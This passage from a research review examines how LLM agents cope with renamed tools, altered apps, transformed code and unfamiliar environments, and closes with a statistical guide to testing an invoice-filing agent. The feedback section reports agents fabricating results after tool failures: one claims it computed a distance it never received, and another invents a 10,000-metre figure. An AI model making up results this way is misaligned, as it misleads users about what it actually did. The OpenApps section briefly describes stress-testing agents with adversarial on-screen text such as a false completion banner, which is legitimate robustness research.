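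The researchers changed the name of one tool at a time and kept its description accurate, so the agent could read about the change before it acted. For example, `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` or `Tool_r6t7`. In a harsher test, the old name stayed in the list with a description that ruled out its old use, and a new tool did the job. The table gives the percentage of all test questions answered correctly.

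| Change | Imitation: distance tool | Imitation: coordinates tool | Imitation: price tool | RL: distance tool | RL: coordinates tool | RL: price tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Word or digit inserted | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.9 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 90.9 |
| Synonyms | 81.6 | 75.5 | 78.5 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| Random identifier | 60.2 | 68.4 | 66.8 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 79.2 |
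| Old name, different use | 51.6 | 57.0 | 40.8 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 64.3 |

Two other changes, both slight, had almost no effect. When the keyword that introduces a tool's inputs changed from `args` to `arguments`, the imitation agent scored 81.6% and the reinforcement-learning agent 92.4%. When the format of the tools' results changed, they scored 82.2% and 90.5%. In the published example of the new format, the word "is" replaces a colon.

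Random identifiers did much more damage, and the averages understate it because only one tool in 12 had changed. About 28% of the questions were about distances. If the distance tool's new name affected only those questions, the imitation agent lost more than three-quarters of them and the reinforcement-learning agent lost about one in eight.

Lv and colleagues conclude that imitation makes an agent depend on familiar names, while reinforcement learning teaches it to read the descriptions. But the untrained model, which had never practised with these tools, also lost between 21% and 26% of its correct answers when random identifiers replaced the names. The imitation agent lost about the same proportion, between 17% and 27%. Meaningful names probably helped both of them by indicating what a tool does, as they may have done in the planning problems. The imitation agent's loss is therefore weak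 evidence that it had memorized the names.

The inserted digit gives clearer evidence. The name `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` is still easy to understand, and the untrained model scored almost the same with it. But the imitation agent's score fell by 15 points and its share of invalid calls rose from about 0.5% to 17%, apparently because it had learned the exact original name. Inserting "the" or "for" into the other two names lowered its score by less than a point, so even this agent could often handle a small change.

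In the test with the reused name, the imitation agent often called the old tool despite its description. The reinforcement-learning agent almost never called the old coordinates tool, but it still lost 18 points. It also made fewer calls than usual, so it may have avoided looking up coordinates altogether.

Reinforcement learning didn't help much when the order of the steps changed. The original tools looked up coordinates from a name, a phone number from coordinates, and a name from a phone number. When the researchers reversed these lookups and described the new order in the documentation, the imitation agent scored 39.7% and the reinforcement-learning agent 43.6%. Both often still followed the old order. The reinforcement-learning agent had learned to read what a single tool does, but it seems to have memorized the order in which to use the tools.

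### Repairing the imitation agent

Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the imitation agent's training examples. Some showed how to correct a call after a tool returned an unexpected message, some ended in a fatal error that the agent had to report, and some used paraphrased tool names and descriptions.

This repaired most of the failures it targeted. In the test where the price tool's old name had a different use, the ordinary imitation agent lost 50% of its success rate and the repaired one lost 4%. When a tool's message named a replacement, the loss fell from 45% to 5%. The repaired agent declined to answer 99.6% of the questions that a fatal error had made impossible, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary agent. Its small losses elsewhere suggest that it had not simply started refusing everything.

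Each kind of altered example mostly helped with its own kind of problem. Paraphrased names alone cut the loss in the reused-name test to 15%, but the loss after redirection was still 34%. Unexpected messages alone cut the loss after redirection to 3%, but the loss in the reused-name test was still 30%. Similarly, moving the coin in a few CoinRun training levels taught agents to look for it.

It is unclear how far the repair extends. Lv and colleagues give no results for the repaired agent on plain renaming. They give a figure for the reversed lookups, but the ordinary agent's figures beside it match a different test, which moved the tools and questions to a medical setting. The altered examples may therefore have done little to stop the agent from following a memorized order of steps.

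### Harder tasks and unfamiliar environments

A renamed tool is a small change to a familiar task. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied larger ones. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments:

- WebShop, an online shop
- SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine
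- TextCraft, based on crafting items in Minecraft
- ALFWorld, a set of household tasks
- BabyAI, a grid world.

The researchers split each environment's tasks into an easy half and a hard half, based on how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. They then trained agents on one half and tested them on both. The table shows that model's average score on the hard tasks over eight attempts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

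| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

In the first three environments, training on easy tasks brought more than 90% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. An agent that had only memorized solutions to the easy tasks could not have improved this much. But part of the gain may have come from learning the interface, such as which commands the environment accepts, because that knowledge is equally useful on easy and hard tasks.

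If so, much of the gain should disappear in an environment with a different interface, and it did. On average, the 7-billion-parameter agents gained about 41 points in the environment they had trained in and 3.4 points in the others. The next table gives their scores in all five environments.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
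| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Shopping has little in common with moving around a grid, so there is no reason to expect equal scores across a row. A fair minimum is that training in one environment should not make the agent worse in another, and most pairs of environments meet it. The largest gain was in WebShop after training in SearchQA, and Xi and colleagues found a skill that both require. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box. After training, it searched for the important details.

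The largest loss was also in WebShop, where training in BabyAI cut the score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list. If so, the list was a shortcut, like the scoreboard in Sonic. But when the 3-billion-parameter model was trained in BabyAI, its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The missing list therefore can't fully explain the loss unless the smaller model learned to use the list differently.

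Training in a second environment usually preserved what the agent had learned in the first. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained in WebShop scored 82.5 in TextCraft after further training there, slightly more than an agent trained only in TextCraft. Its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. Transfer to unfamiliar environments was therefore poor because the agent had not yet learned the skills they require, not because the model lacks the capacity for several skills.

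### Apps in dark mode, German and misleading text

After training, agents also encounter unfamiliar interfaces. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. Testers can change the apps' appearance and content by editing a settings file. The researchers tested seven agents on 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 trials.

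The apps came in a default version and seven variants. Three variants changed only the appearance, with a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or a hard-to-read font. The other four changed the text by translating it into German, lengthening the descriptions, or adding misleading or adversarial passages, such as a banner with a message that the task was already complete. A program checked the final state of the app, so an agent could succeed by any route.

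For many of the agents, success rates varied by more than 50% from one version to another. Kimi-VL, a small open-weight model, varied the most, with average success ranging from 4% to 63%. These averages leave out tasks an agent never completed in any version.

Kimi-VL struggled mainly with changes to the text on the screen, not its colours, so its fall only superficially resembles the Breakout agent's collapse after someone added a rectangle to the screen. On the task of opening a particular app, it succeeded 93% of the time in the default version and every time in the dark and black-and-white versions. It succeeded 12.5% of the time with adversarial text and never when the app was in German. Using a German app with English instructions requires some knowledge of German, and ignoring a false banner requires judgement. A low score on those versions may show that the model lacks these skills,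 which is useful to know but is not evidence that it memorized the default app.

UI-TARS, an agent that works only from screenshots, is a closer match to the game tests. It removed a saved place from the map in 93% of trials with the default version and in none with the dark theme. It succeeded every time in black and white, with the difficult font and in German. It was also more likely to repeat the same actions in a loop with the dark theme. Every button was in the same place and did the same thing, so the failure must have come from how the agent read the screenshots.

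Some changes raised scores. Qwen2.5-VL opened the right app 6% of the time in the default version, 90% with long descriptions and 100% with misleading ones. A tester who treated the default as normal and every other version as a disturbance would have missed that the default was one of the versions on which this agent did worst.

The spread between the best and worst versions is less reliable for individual tasks. When asked to forward a message, GPT-4o succeeded between 0% and 43% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet between 20% and 100%. Several of the published percentages, such as 22.22% and 33.33%, suggest that there were only a few runs per version. Suppose that an agent's true success rate is 40% in all eight versions and that it has eight tries at each. The standard deviation of each measured rate is

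$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{8}} \approx 0.17$$

The highest of eight such rates exceeds the lowest by about 2.8 standard deviations on average, or nearly 50 percentage points, so a large part of the swings for GPT-4o and Claude could be chance. Kimi-VL's fall is an average over many tasks and is too large to be explained by chance.

Ullrich and colleagues also found that, for Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice that between repeated runs of one version. Testing these three agents many times on a single version would give a precise score but a misleading idea of how well they would do on other versions.

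### Renamed and rearranged code

Coding agents have much more text to read than the agents in OpenApps, and they can run the program they are changing. In the master's thesis *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, Drăgoi (2026) altered whole software projects without changing their behaviour. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.1-codex. They worked on 25 tasks from two Java projects.

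Each task had an original version and three altered ones, which added changes cumulatively:

1. Renaming gave classes, methods and variables new names, about 900 per task. A language model suggested plausible alternatives, and a program applied each one consistently.
2. Restructuring rewrote the control flow, for example by turning one kind of loop into another or reversing an if-statement and swapping its branches.
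3. Reordering shuffled the methods within each class.

The project's tests and the task description also used the new names. All the changes could therefore be inspected, and a correct solution to the original version can be translated into a correct solution to each of the others.

Drăgoi ran each agent ten times on each version and measured the share of the project's tests that passed. Compared with the original, Claude Code's average was 2.6 points higher after renaming, 1.6 higher after restructuring and 2.1 higher with all three changes. Codex's differences were −0.3, +1.3 and +0.1. None of these differences was statistically significant.

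Claude Code's score improved after renaming mostly because fewer runs produced code that didn't compile, which scored zero. These failures fell from 4.1% of runs on the original to 1.6% after renaming, a difference of about six runs. Among runs that compiled, both agents scored within 0.3 points of their original result on every altered version.

A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, so Drăgoi also tested for equivalence. Scores were within 2.5 points of the original on 19 of 25 tasks for Claude Code and 13 of 24 for Codex, and the test was inconclusive on the rest. When Codex repeated the same task under the same conditions, its scores had an average standard deviation of 10.6 points, far more than the effect of any alteration. The agents' token use could also vary widely without changing the score. On one fully altered task, Codex used between 1.7 million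 and 19.1 million tokens and got the same score in all ten runs.

These results might look less steady under stricter scoring. Most tasks had between 100 and 400 tests, including ones that the code already passed before the agent changed it. An incomplete fix that failed 5 of 200 tests would score 97.5%, although most coding benchmarks would count it as a failure. A change in how often the agents fully solved a task could therefore be hard to see in the average score.

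The alterations were also fairly mild. To save time, Drăgoi renamed things only in the files that the correct solution edits and in closely connected files, so an agent could still recognize the project from the rest. The new names made sense, so they were more like the synonyms in the study of map tools than its random identifiers. Those synonyms also had little effect, especially on the agent trained by reinforcement learning.

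Both agents seemed to explore more when the code was unfamiliar. With all three changes, Claude Code read about 16% more lines and Codex about 14% more, and both ran more searches. Only Claude Code's increase in lines read was statistically significant. That result came from 13 tasks, and with so many comparisons one or two would probably be significant by chance. Drăgoi suggests that the agents relied less on memorized patterns and more on what they had just read, which would explain both the extra reading and the steady scores. The agents may also have read more because reordered methods take longer to find.

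### Whether stronger agents vary less

The studies of small trained agents and of finished ones both show that sensible new names hurt performance only to a limited degree when the agent can read what has changed. They also show that, as in Breakout, an agent that copes with one harmless change may not cope with another.

The evidence that stronger agents vary less is mixed. Of the two map-tool agents, the one with the higher score also varied less, but both had the same underlying model, so the difference came from training, not model size. In the five text environments, the larger model gained about as much from training elsewhere as the smaller one (3.4 points on average, compared with 3.3), and it had the biggest single loss in WebShop.

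In OpenApps, the three agents whose results varied most across versions were all open-weight models, while GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had higher scores overall. The stronger agents' results were steadier partly because of those higher scores. An agent that succeeds half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5 from run to run, while one that succeeds 95% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.22. GPT-4o completed several of the default tasks every time, so its score on them could not rise. Its success rate varied widely when it had to forward a message, which was hard for it. To find out whether strong agents are more robust, a tester needs tasks on which they sometimes fail.

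The newest models in these studies are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1-codex, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Results for later models come mostly from other kinds of test, such as the renamed planning problems, the tools whose names moved without warning and ARC-AGI-3. The best models scored high on those tests, so a current frontier agent is unlikely to fail because a tool has been renamed, provided the tool has a clear description. But none of those tests involved a redesigned app or a large body of altered code, and some of the models did extra work when the names changed.

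### Recovering through feedback

Drăgoi proposes that feedback protects coding agents. An agent can run a program and read the output, so it doesn't have to predict it. Earlier researchers tested language models on altered code without letting them run it. In one study that the thesis cites, seven models did 4.1% to 16.0% worse at repairing programs after similar changes. In another, where models had to predict a program's output, accuracy fell by up to 68% for GPT-5.2, a newer model than the one in Codex.

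The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of feedback because the tasks and models differ in too many other ways. A cleaner experiment would give the same agent the same altered code twice, once with permission to run the tests and once without.

A simple calculation shows how much feedback could matter. Suppose a task takes $n$ tool calls, the agent uses an outdated name in each with probability $q$, and it recovers from each mistake with probability $r$. If the calls are independent, it completes the task with probability

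$$\left(1 - q(1 - r)\right)^n$$

An agent that makes four calls, with a 20% chance of using an old name in each, succeeds 41% of the time if it never recovers from its mistakes and 92% if it recovers from 90% of them. It relies on the old names equally in both cases, so the tester has to count wrong calls as well as successes, as in the corridor with swapped actions.

The value of $r$ depends on what information the feedback contains and on whether the agent has learned to use it. Lv and colleagues measured both. They added a spare tool that did the same job as one of the originals, then made the original fail in different ways. The table gives the range of scores across the three tools.

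| Response from the original tool | Imitation agent | Reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Normal result | 81–82% | 89–90% |
| Error that names the spare tool | 49–65% | 89–90% |
| Error with no suggestion | 46–61% | 54–76% |
| Empty result | 46–62% | 50–69% |

When the message named the replacement, the reinforcement-learning agent recovered completely. It did worse when it had to work out that another tool would work. The imitation agent had the same documentation and messages, but gained little from even the most helpful message. In one published example, the distance tool returned a message that it was unavailable, and the agent replied that it had calculated the distance and gave a figure. This resembles the Brute's open-loop behaviour. The worked examples showed only successful calls, so the agent had no reason to learn that a result could change its next step.

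Reinforcement learning didn't solve this completely. When a tool failed and had no substitute, that agent usually noticed the error but often made up an answer anyway. In one case it said the distance tool wasn't available and then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. Its training questions had all been answerable, so giving up had never earned a reward.

ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so the agent can see that it made a mistake but not how to correct it. Xi and colleagues think this limited feedback is one reason skills from other environments transferred poorly to ALFWorld. A compiler error, by contrast, usually gives the line and the unknown name, so a coding agent that still uses an old name can often fix it in one step.

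Trying again without new information helps only if the attempts differ. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on Sokoban puzzles. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. With eight independent attempts, each with a 25.6% chance of success, that figure would have been about 91%. Differences in puzzle difficulty explain part of the gap, but the eight-attempt rate fell while the single-attempt rate rose, so training probably made the attempts more alike. An agent like that may repeat a failed approach after a change to its tools, apps or code, however many tries it gets.

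## Building a valid variation test for a software agent

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to file its invoices and wants to know whether the agent depends on the current names of its tools and folders. The tester needs two versions of the same working environment, one with the current names and one with new names, and a good reason to expect equal results in both.

In the original version, five invoices are waiting in a folder called `Inbox`. The agent has to move each one to the right folder and enter its amount in a ledger. A rules file says that electricity, water, phone and internet bills belong in `Utilities`, and that any invoice without an order number goes to `Needs review`. The tester chooses these new names:

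| Original | Renamed |
|---|---|
| tool `read_invoice` | tool `open_bill` |
| tool `move_file` | tool `relocate_document` |
| tool `add_ledger_entry` | tool `record_expense` |
| folder `Inbox` | folder `Arrivals` |
| folder `Utilities` | folder `Services` |
| folder `Needs review` | folder `On hold` |

### Stating the symmetry and applying it everywhere

The tester first writes down the claim the test depends on. Each translated tool call should do in the renamed office what the original call did in the original, the agent should see the translated result, and the checker should return the same verdict for matching final states. The renaming also has to be reversible, so `Utilities` and `Needs review` can't both become `Services`.

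The claim should also list what stays the same, such as suppliers, amounts, dates and the order of items. Many programs list folders alphabetically, so renaming the `Needs review` folder to `On hold` might also change its place in the list. The tester can keep the same order in both versions so that only the names differ.

The old names may appear in the tool documentation, the request, the rules file, error messages and the file paths stored in the ledger. A simple search-and-replace would miss some of these and change things it shouldn't, such as the name of a supplier called Northern Utilities. *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* (2026), a study of how agents find tools, renamed 3,220 mentions in documentation, six in queries and between 610 and 723 in each set of usage examples. It replaced ordinary words only where the text clearly used them as tool names, so some brand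 names may have remained.

Another option is to leave the office unchanged and translate messages between the agent and its tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with airline customer-service tasks. The agent might see a parameter called `reservationId`, which a program changed back to `reservation_id` before running the call, so the database and the checker could stay as they were. The paper also changed date and time formats. Most of its 15 models scored near the maximum on this part of the test.

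A translator has to cover error messages too. If the invoice agent misspells a folder name and the error message lists `Utilities` as an option, the agent learns a name that doesn't work.

If the tester rebuilds the office instead, the checker needs the new names too, and it must not require names the agent cannot know. *ALIAS* (2026) examines this problem in tasks where models write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how software should behave. Renaming lowered the correctness of Claude Opus 4.8 by about a third, a drop that would count as memorization under one existing test. But the drop was concentrated in 78 tasks where the checker required random names the model had never seen. On the 33 tasks that stated every name, correctness fell by 7.3 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

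### Replaying a translated solution

The tester next writes a reference solution, a list of tool calls that files all five invoices correctly in the original office. A program translates the list into the new names and runs it in the renamed office. Every reply should match the original reply once its names are translated back, and the checker should accept the result. If either check fails, the tester has broken something, and the agent's score would be meaningless.

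Two more replays take little extra work. The untranslated solution should fail in the renamed office, which confirms that the change took effect. An agent that does nothing should fail in both versions, which confirms that the task isn't trivial.

Such errors are common enough to matter. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions of 361 desktop tasks to make them clearer. They had to correct 25 of the new instructions by hand, because the wording had made 20 tasks impossible and five trivial. One task was to brighten a dim picture. The checker's program had a misleading name, and the rewritten instruction asked for a darker picture, which the checker would reject.

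The original tasks may be faulty too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test set, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. When they compared the two sets, every model's accuracy was considerably higher on the 26 sound tasks.

A successful replay shows that a solution exists, but not that the agent can find it. The person who wrote the reference solution already knew what `Services` meant. So the tester should check that the agent can read what each new name means before it has to use it, or ask someone who has seen only the renamed version to do the task.

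In the invoice test, the agent can find the new names in the documentation and rules file, so it doesn't need a warning that the names used to be different unless it keeps notes between sessions. The tester should clear any such notes first, because notes that mention `Utilities` would make this a test of how the agent recovers from outdated information, which may be worth testing separately.

### Comparing final states

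Each run starts from a fresh copy of the office. After a run with the new names, a program changes the names in the final state back to the originals and compares the result with the expected state. All five invoices should be in the right folders, the ledger should have five new entries with the right amounts, and nothing else should have changed. The tester decides beforehand which differences to ignore, such as the times of the entries or the order in which the agent made them.

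*ReliabilityBench*, released in January 2026, also judges agents by the final state, but it changes the wording of the request instead of the tools or folders. It has five tasks in each of four areas: scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer called Bob. Light changes use synonyms, other date formats and a different order of requirements. Medium changes add paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request.

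The test covered two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with two agent designs each. With medium changes, Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% and GPT-4o's from 95.0% to 88.8%. Each rate comes from 160 episodes, so Gemini's failures rose from 5 to 19 and GPT-4o's from 8 to 18.

The 160 episodes came from only 20 tasks, with eight episodes for each. Gemini's drop is about three times its standard error if the episodes are treated as independent, but two tasks that became too hard could account for all 14 of its extra failures. The overall rates don't show whether this happened. The medium changes also make the request harder to follow, because the agent has to work out which instruction a correction replaces. Some of the loss may reflect this added difficulty instead of reliance on particular wording. The paper lists its artificial tasks, its two models and its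 two runs per setting as limitations.

The flight checker is also looser than the invoice checker. It checks for Bob's confirmed reservation on the cheaper flight, so, as described, it would accept an agent that also booked him on the expensive one. Gross and colleagues warn that many metamorphic relations reveal few faults because they accept too wide a range of results. For example, an invoice checker that checked only for five files in the right folders would miss an agent that entered every amount twice.

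### Why one failed follow-up proves nothing

Agents often do different things in identical runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents by running each of 12 setups ten times on 500 tasks. The gap between a setup's best and worst success rates ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most probable next token, didn't remove the variation. Two such runs began with the same 93 tokens, but then the model wrote in the first that it would "search" for a piece of code and in the second that it would "check" the source. The runs went on to use different commands, and only the second fixed the bug.

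Suppose the invoice agent completes a task 70% of the time with either set of names. The chance that two runs have different outcomes is

$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

In half of these cases the renamed run is the one that fails, so a success followed by a failure occurs in 21% of pairs even though the names make no difference.

It is also a mistake to retest only the tasks that the agent solved the first time. An agent with a 70% chance of solving each of 100 tasks would solve about 70, then fail about 21 of those on a second attempt. It would seem to have lost 30% of its ability, even if the tester had changed nothing.

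The tester should instead keep all the tasks and compare the two outcomes for each. Suppose 100 invoice tasks, each run once with each set of names, give these results:

| | Succeeds with new names | Fails with new names |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with original names | 68 | 12 |
| Fails with original names | 5 | 15 |

The success rate fell from 80% to 73%. The exact sign test uses only the 17 tasks whose outcome changed. If the names have no effect, each of these is equally likely to have changed in either direction, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 is

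$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{17}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{17} = \frac{18{,}804}{131{,}072} \approx 0.14$$

An agent that doesn't depend on the names would produce a split this uneven about one time in seven, so the result is weak evidence of a drop, and it isn't evidence that the names don't matter. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 1. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the split would have been 24 to 10 and $p$ would have been about 0.02.

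The sign test assumes that nothing except the change being tested affects one whole batch of runs. If the tester runs all the original tasks on Monday and all the renamed ones on Tuesday, a slow server on Tuesday could look like an effect of the new names. Alternating between the two versions avoids this.

### Unchanged reruns as a control

A third batch, run with the original names, shows how many outcomes change between batches even when the names stay the same. If outcomes changed on 17 tasks after the renaming and on 16 between the two original-name batches, then 17 is about the number to expect without any renaming.

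The control can also reveal an effect that the sign test misses. Suppose the new names cause 20 tasks to fail and 20 others to succeed. The sign test shows no effect because the changes cancel out, but 40 changed outcomes is far more than the control's 16. The agent is sensitive to the names even though its average score is the same.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used unchanged reruns as their baseline when they altered the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, dock position and time zone of a computer desktop. They ran every task three times on the normal desktop and counted it as reliable if all three runs succeeded. They then replaced two of those runs with runs on altered desktops. The number of reliable tasks fell by 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was statistically significant in a paired test closely related to the sign test. It fell by 10 for GPT-5 and by one for Kimi 2.5, and neither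 change was significant. Without the unchanged reruns, they could not have told how many tasks become unreliable simply because the agent has to succeed three times.

An agent's overall score can stay steady even when its results on many individual tasks change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran one setup five times on 32 cases. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but 16 cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

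The scoring formula can also make noise look like a loss. Rabanser and colleagues divide the accuracy after a change by the accuracy before it and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 75% to 70% by chance scores 0.93, but one that rises from 70% to 75% by chance scores only 1. The average score over many agents would therefore be below 1 even if the change had no effect.

### More runs or more tasks

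Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of noise. One is the variation between runs of the same task, and the other comes from having picked these tasks and not others. For $N$ tasks with $K$ runs of each version, the variance of the average change in score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{task}} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{task}}$ measures how much the true effect of renaming varies between tasks, and $V_{\text{run}}$ measures the noise in a single pair of runs. Adding more tasks reduces both terms, but adding more runs per task reduces only the second.

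Suppose the agent solves every task 70% of the time with the original names. With the new names it still averages 70%, but its success rate varies between tasks, with a standard deviation of either 10 or 30 points. The table gives the standard error of the measured change, in percentage points.

| Design | Effect varies by 10 points | Effect varies by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run of each version | 6.5 | 6.5 |
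| 100 tasks, ten runs of each version | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 tasks, one run of each version | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If renaming affects all tasks about equally, running each task ten times as often is almost as good as using ten times as many tasks, and usually much easier. If it affects some tasks much more than others, adding new tasks helps more than repeating runs. Wang found that noise between runs is usually larger than noise between tasks in language-model tests, so repeating runs often helps considerably.

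If the company cares only about the 100 tasks that its agent does every week, $V_{\text{task}}$ doesn't matter, and the company only needs more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, on their 500 coding tasks and at a typical level of noise, detecting a difference of two percentage points between two agents takes about nine runs of each. Halving the difference to one point roughly quadruples the number of runs, to 36 of each.

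But rerunning a few tasks many times doesn't make them representative of a wider range of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran one coding task 52 times for each pairing it compared. This can measure performance on that task precisely, but it doesn't show how the same agents would do on another.

### Hidden changes of difficulty

Even a large, statistically significant drop in performance may occur because the renamed office is harder to work in. The symmetry guarantees that the best possible result is the same, but reaching it may take more effort.

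A new name may carry less information than the old one. If the tester renamed `Utilities` as `Power and water`, an agent could reasonably hesitate over the phone bill, even though the rules file still covers it. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test for agents that analyse satellite images, replaces the first word of each tool's name with a supposed synonym. Most of the choices are harmless, such as "derive" for "compute". But it also replaces "zoom" with "widen", which could suggest zooming out instead of in.

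An agent may depend more on its tools' descriptions than on their names. In *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025), an agent fixed broken app builds in 74.0% of attempts with its normal tools and 73.5% when the tools had generic names such as `tool_A`. Masking keywords in the descriptions instead lowered the rate to 63.4%. A tester who renamed the tools and reworded their descriptions at the same time could mistake this loss for dependence on the names.

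Renaming can also make a task easier. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) improved small models' performance by giving tools names closer to those the models had seen in early training. Three people with software experience also rated the clarity of the old and new names of 199 tools from 1 to 5. The new name `ascii_converter` scored three points higher than `Figlet`, while `compare_options` scored 1.67 points lower than `ProductComparison`. The invoice tester could collect similar ratings before running the agent and keep only new names that are about as clear as the old ones.

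Longer names take up more of the model's context window, so the tester should compare the total length of both versions. In a separate experiment, *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index* controls strictly for length by replacing each usage example with text about other tools that has exactly the same number of tokens. For the invoice agent, it may be enough to choose names of similar length and set a generous length limit for both versions.

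Broken links are easier to overlook. An old ledger entry might contain the path `Utilities/march.pdf`, which breaks when the folder is renamed. Running the reference solution would not reveal this if it never opened that file, but an agent that looked up last month's phone bill would encounter the broken path. A program should therefore check that every stored path works in both versions.

Some other changes to tools keep the same possible outcomes but change how much work the agent has to do. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tests renaming alongside eight other changes to how tools are defined, and discusses the choice between many small tools and a few large ones. If one new tool both moved an invoice and recorded its amount, the agent would need fewer calls and have fewer chances to make a mistake, so a tester would be wrong to expect equal scores before and after the change.

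### When the training data is unknown

The largest difference from the game studies, which remains after the tester has allowed for noise and difficulty, is that the company doesn't know what its agent was trained on. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun had trained the agents themselves, so they knew the coin had always been at the right-hand end. The company's agent may have trained on thousands of offices with a `Utilities` folder or on none. A drop in performance therefore shows that the agent is sensitive to the new names, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent memorized the old ones.

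*ALIAS* measured how much renaming can lower correctness without memorization. On tasks that a Qwen model had never seen, renaming lowered correctness by 4.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 8.4), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

An agent whose score doesn't drop may still have memorized something. It may recognize a disguised task, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Sokoban, or its memory may not affect the score. In *ALIAS*, training models on the original TLA+ files raised the probabilities they assigned to the text of those files but didn't measurably change their correctness.

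Tasks written after the model's release help to separate these explanations, as an invented planning domain would. If losing helpful names lowers scores by 5 points on the new tasks and by 12 on tasks that may have been in the training data, the 5-point drop estimates the effect of the names themselves. The remaining 7 points are better evidence of memorization, provided the two sets are similar in difficulty and have equally clear names.

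Using several unrelated sets of new names guards against an unlucky choice of words. With five alternatives, the original names have a one-in-six chance of scoring best even if they are no different from the others. Nineteen alternatives would reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, the original names may score best because they are the clearest, which is another reason to collect ratings.

A tester who compares many sets of names or many models must also correct for the number of comparisons. Twelve independent tests at a 5% significance threshold have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *MathConstruct* (2025) compared 12 models on original and reworded mathematics problems. The gap for OpenAI's o1-mini, 4.0 ± 3.6 percentage points, was significant on its own but not after a correction for the 12 comparisons.

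The most direct evidence comes from models with known training data. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv et al., 2026), a study of map tools, tested the same model before and after training on worked examples. The table shows the results when a tool's old name stayed in the list but had a different use.

| Measure | Distance tool | Coordinates tool | Price tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost, before training | 22% | 35% | 30% |
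| Correct answers lost, after training | 37% | 31% | 50% |
| Calls to the old tool, before training | 7.9% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Calls to the old tool, after training | 22.0% | 7.6% | 23.4% |

As with the random identifiers, the untrained model also lost many correct answers, and for the coordinates tool it lost a slightly larger share than the trained model. But in all three cases, calls to the old tool were much more frequent after training, as expected from an agent that had learned the old names. The invoice tester should likewise record every attempt to call `move_file` or open `Utilities` in the renamed office. Such attempts are stronger evidence of habit than a lower score, although a model might also guess these common names without having learned them from this office.

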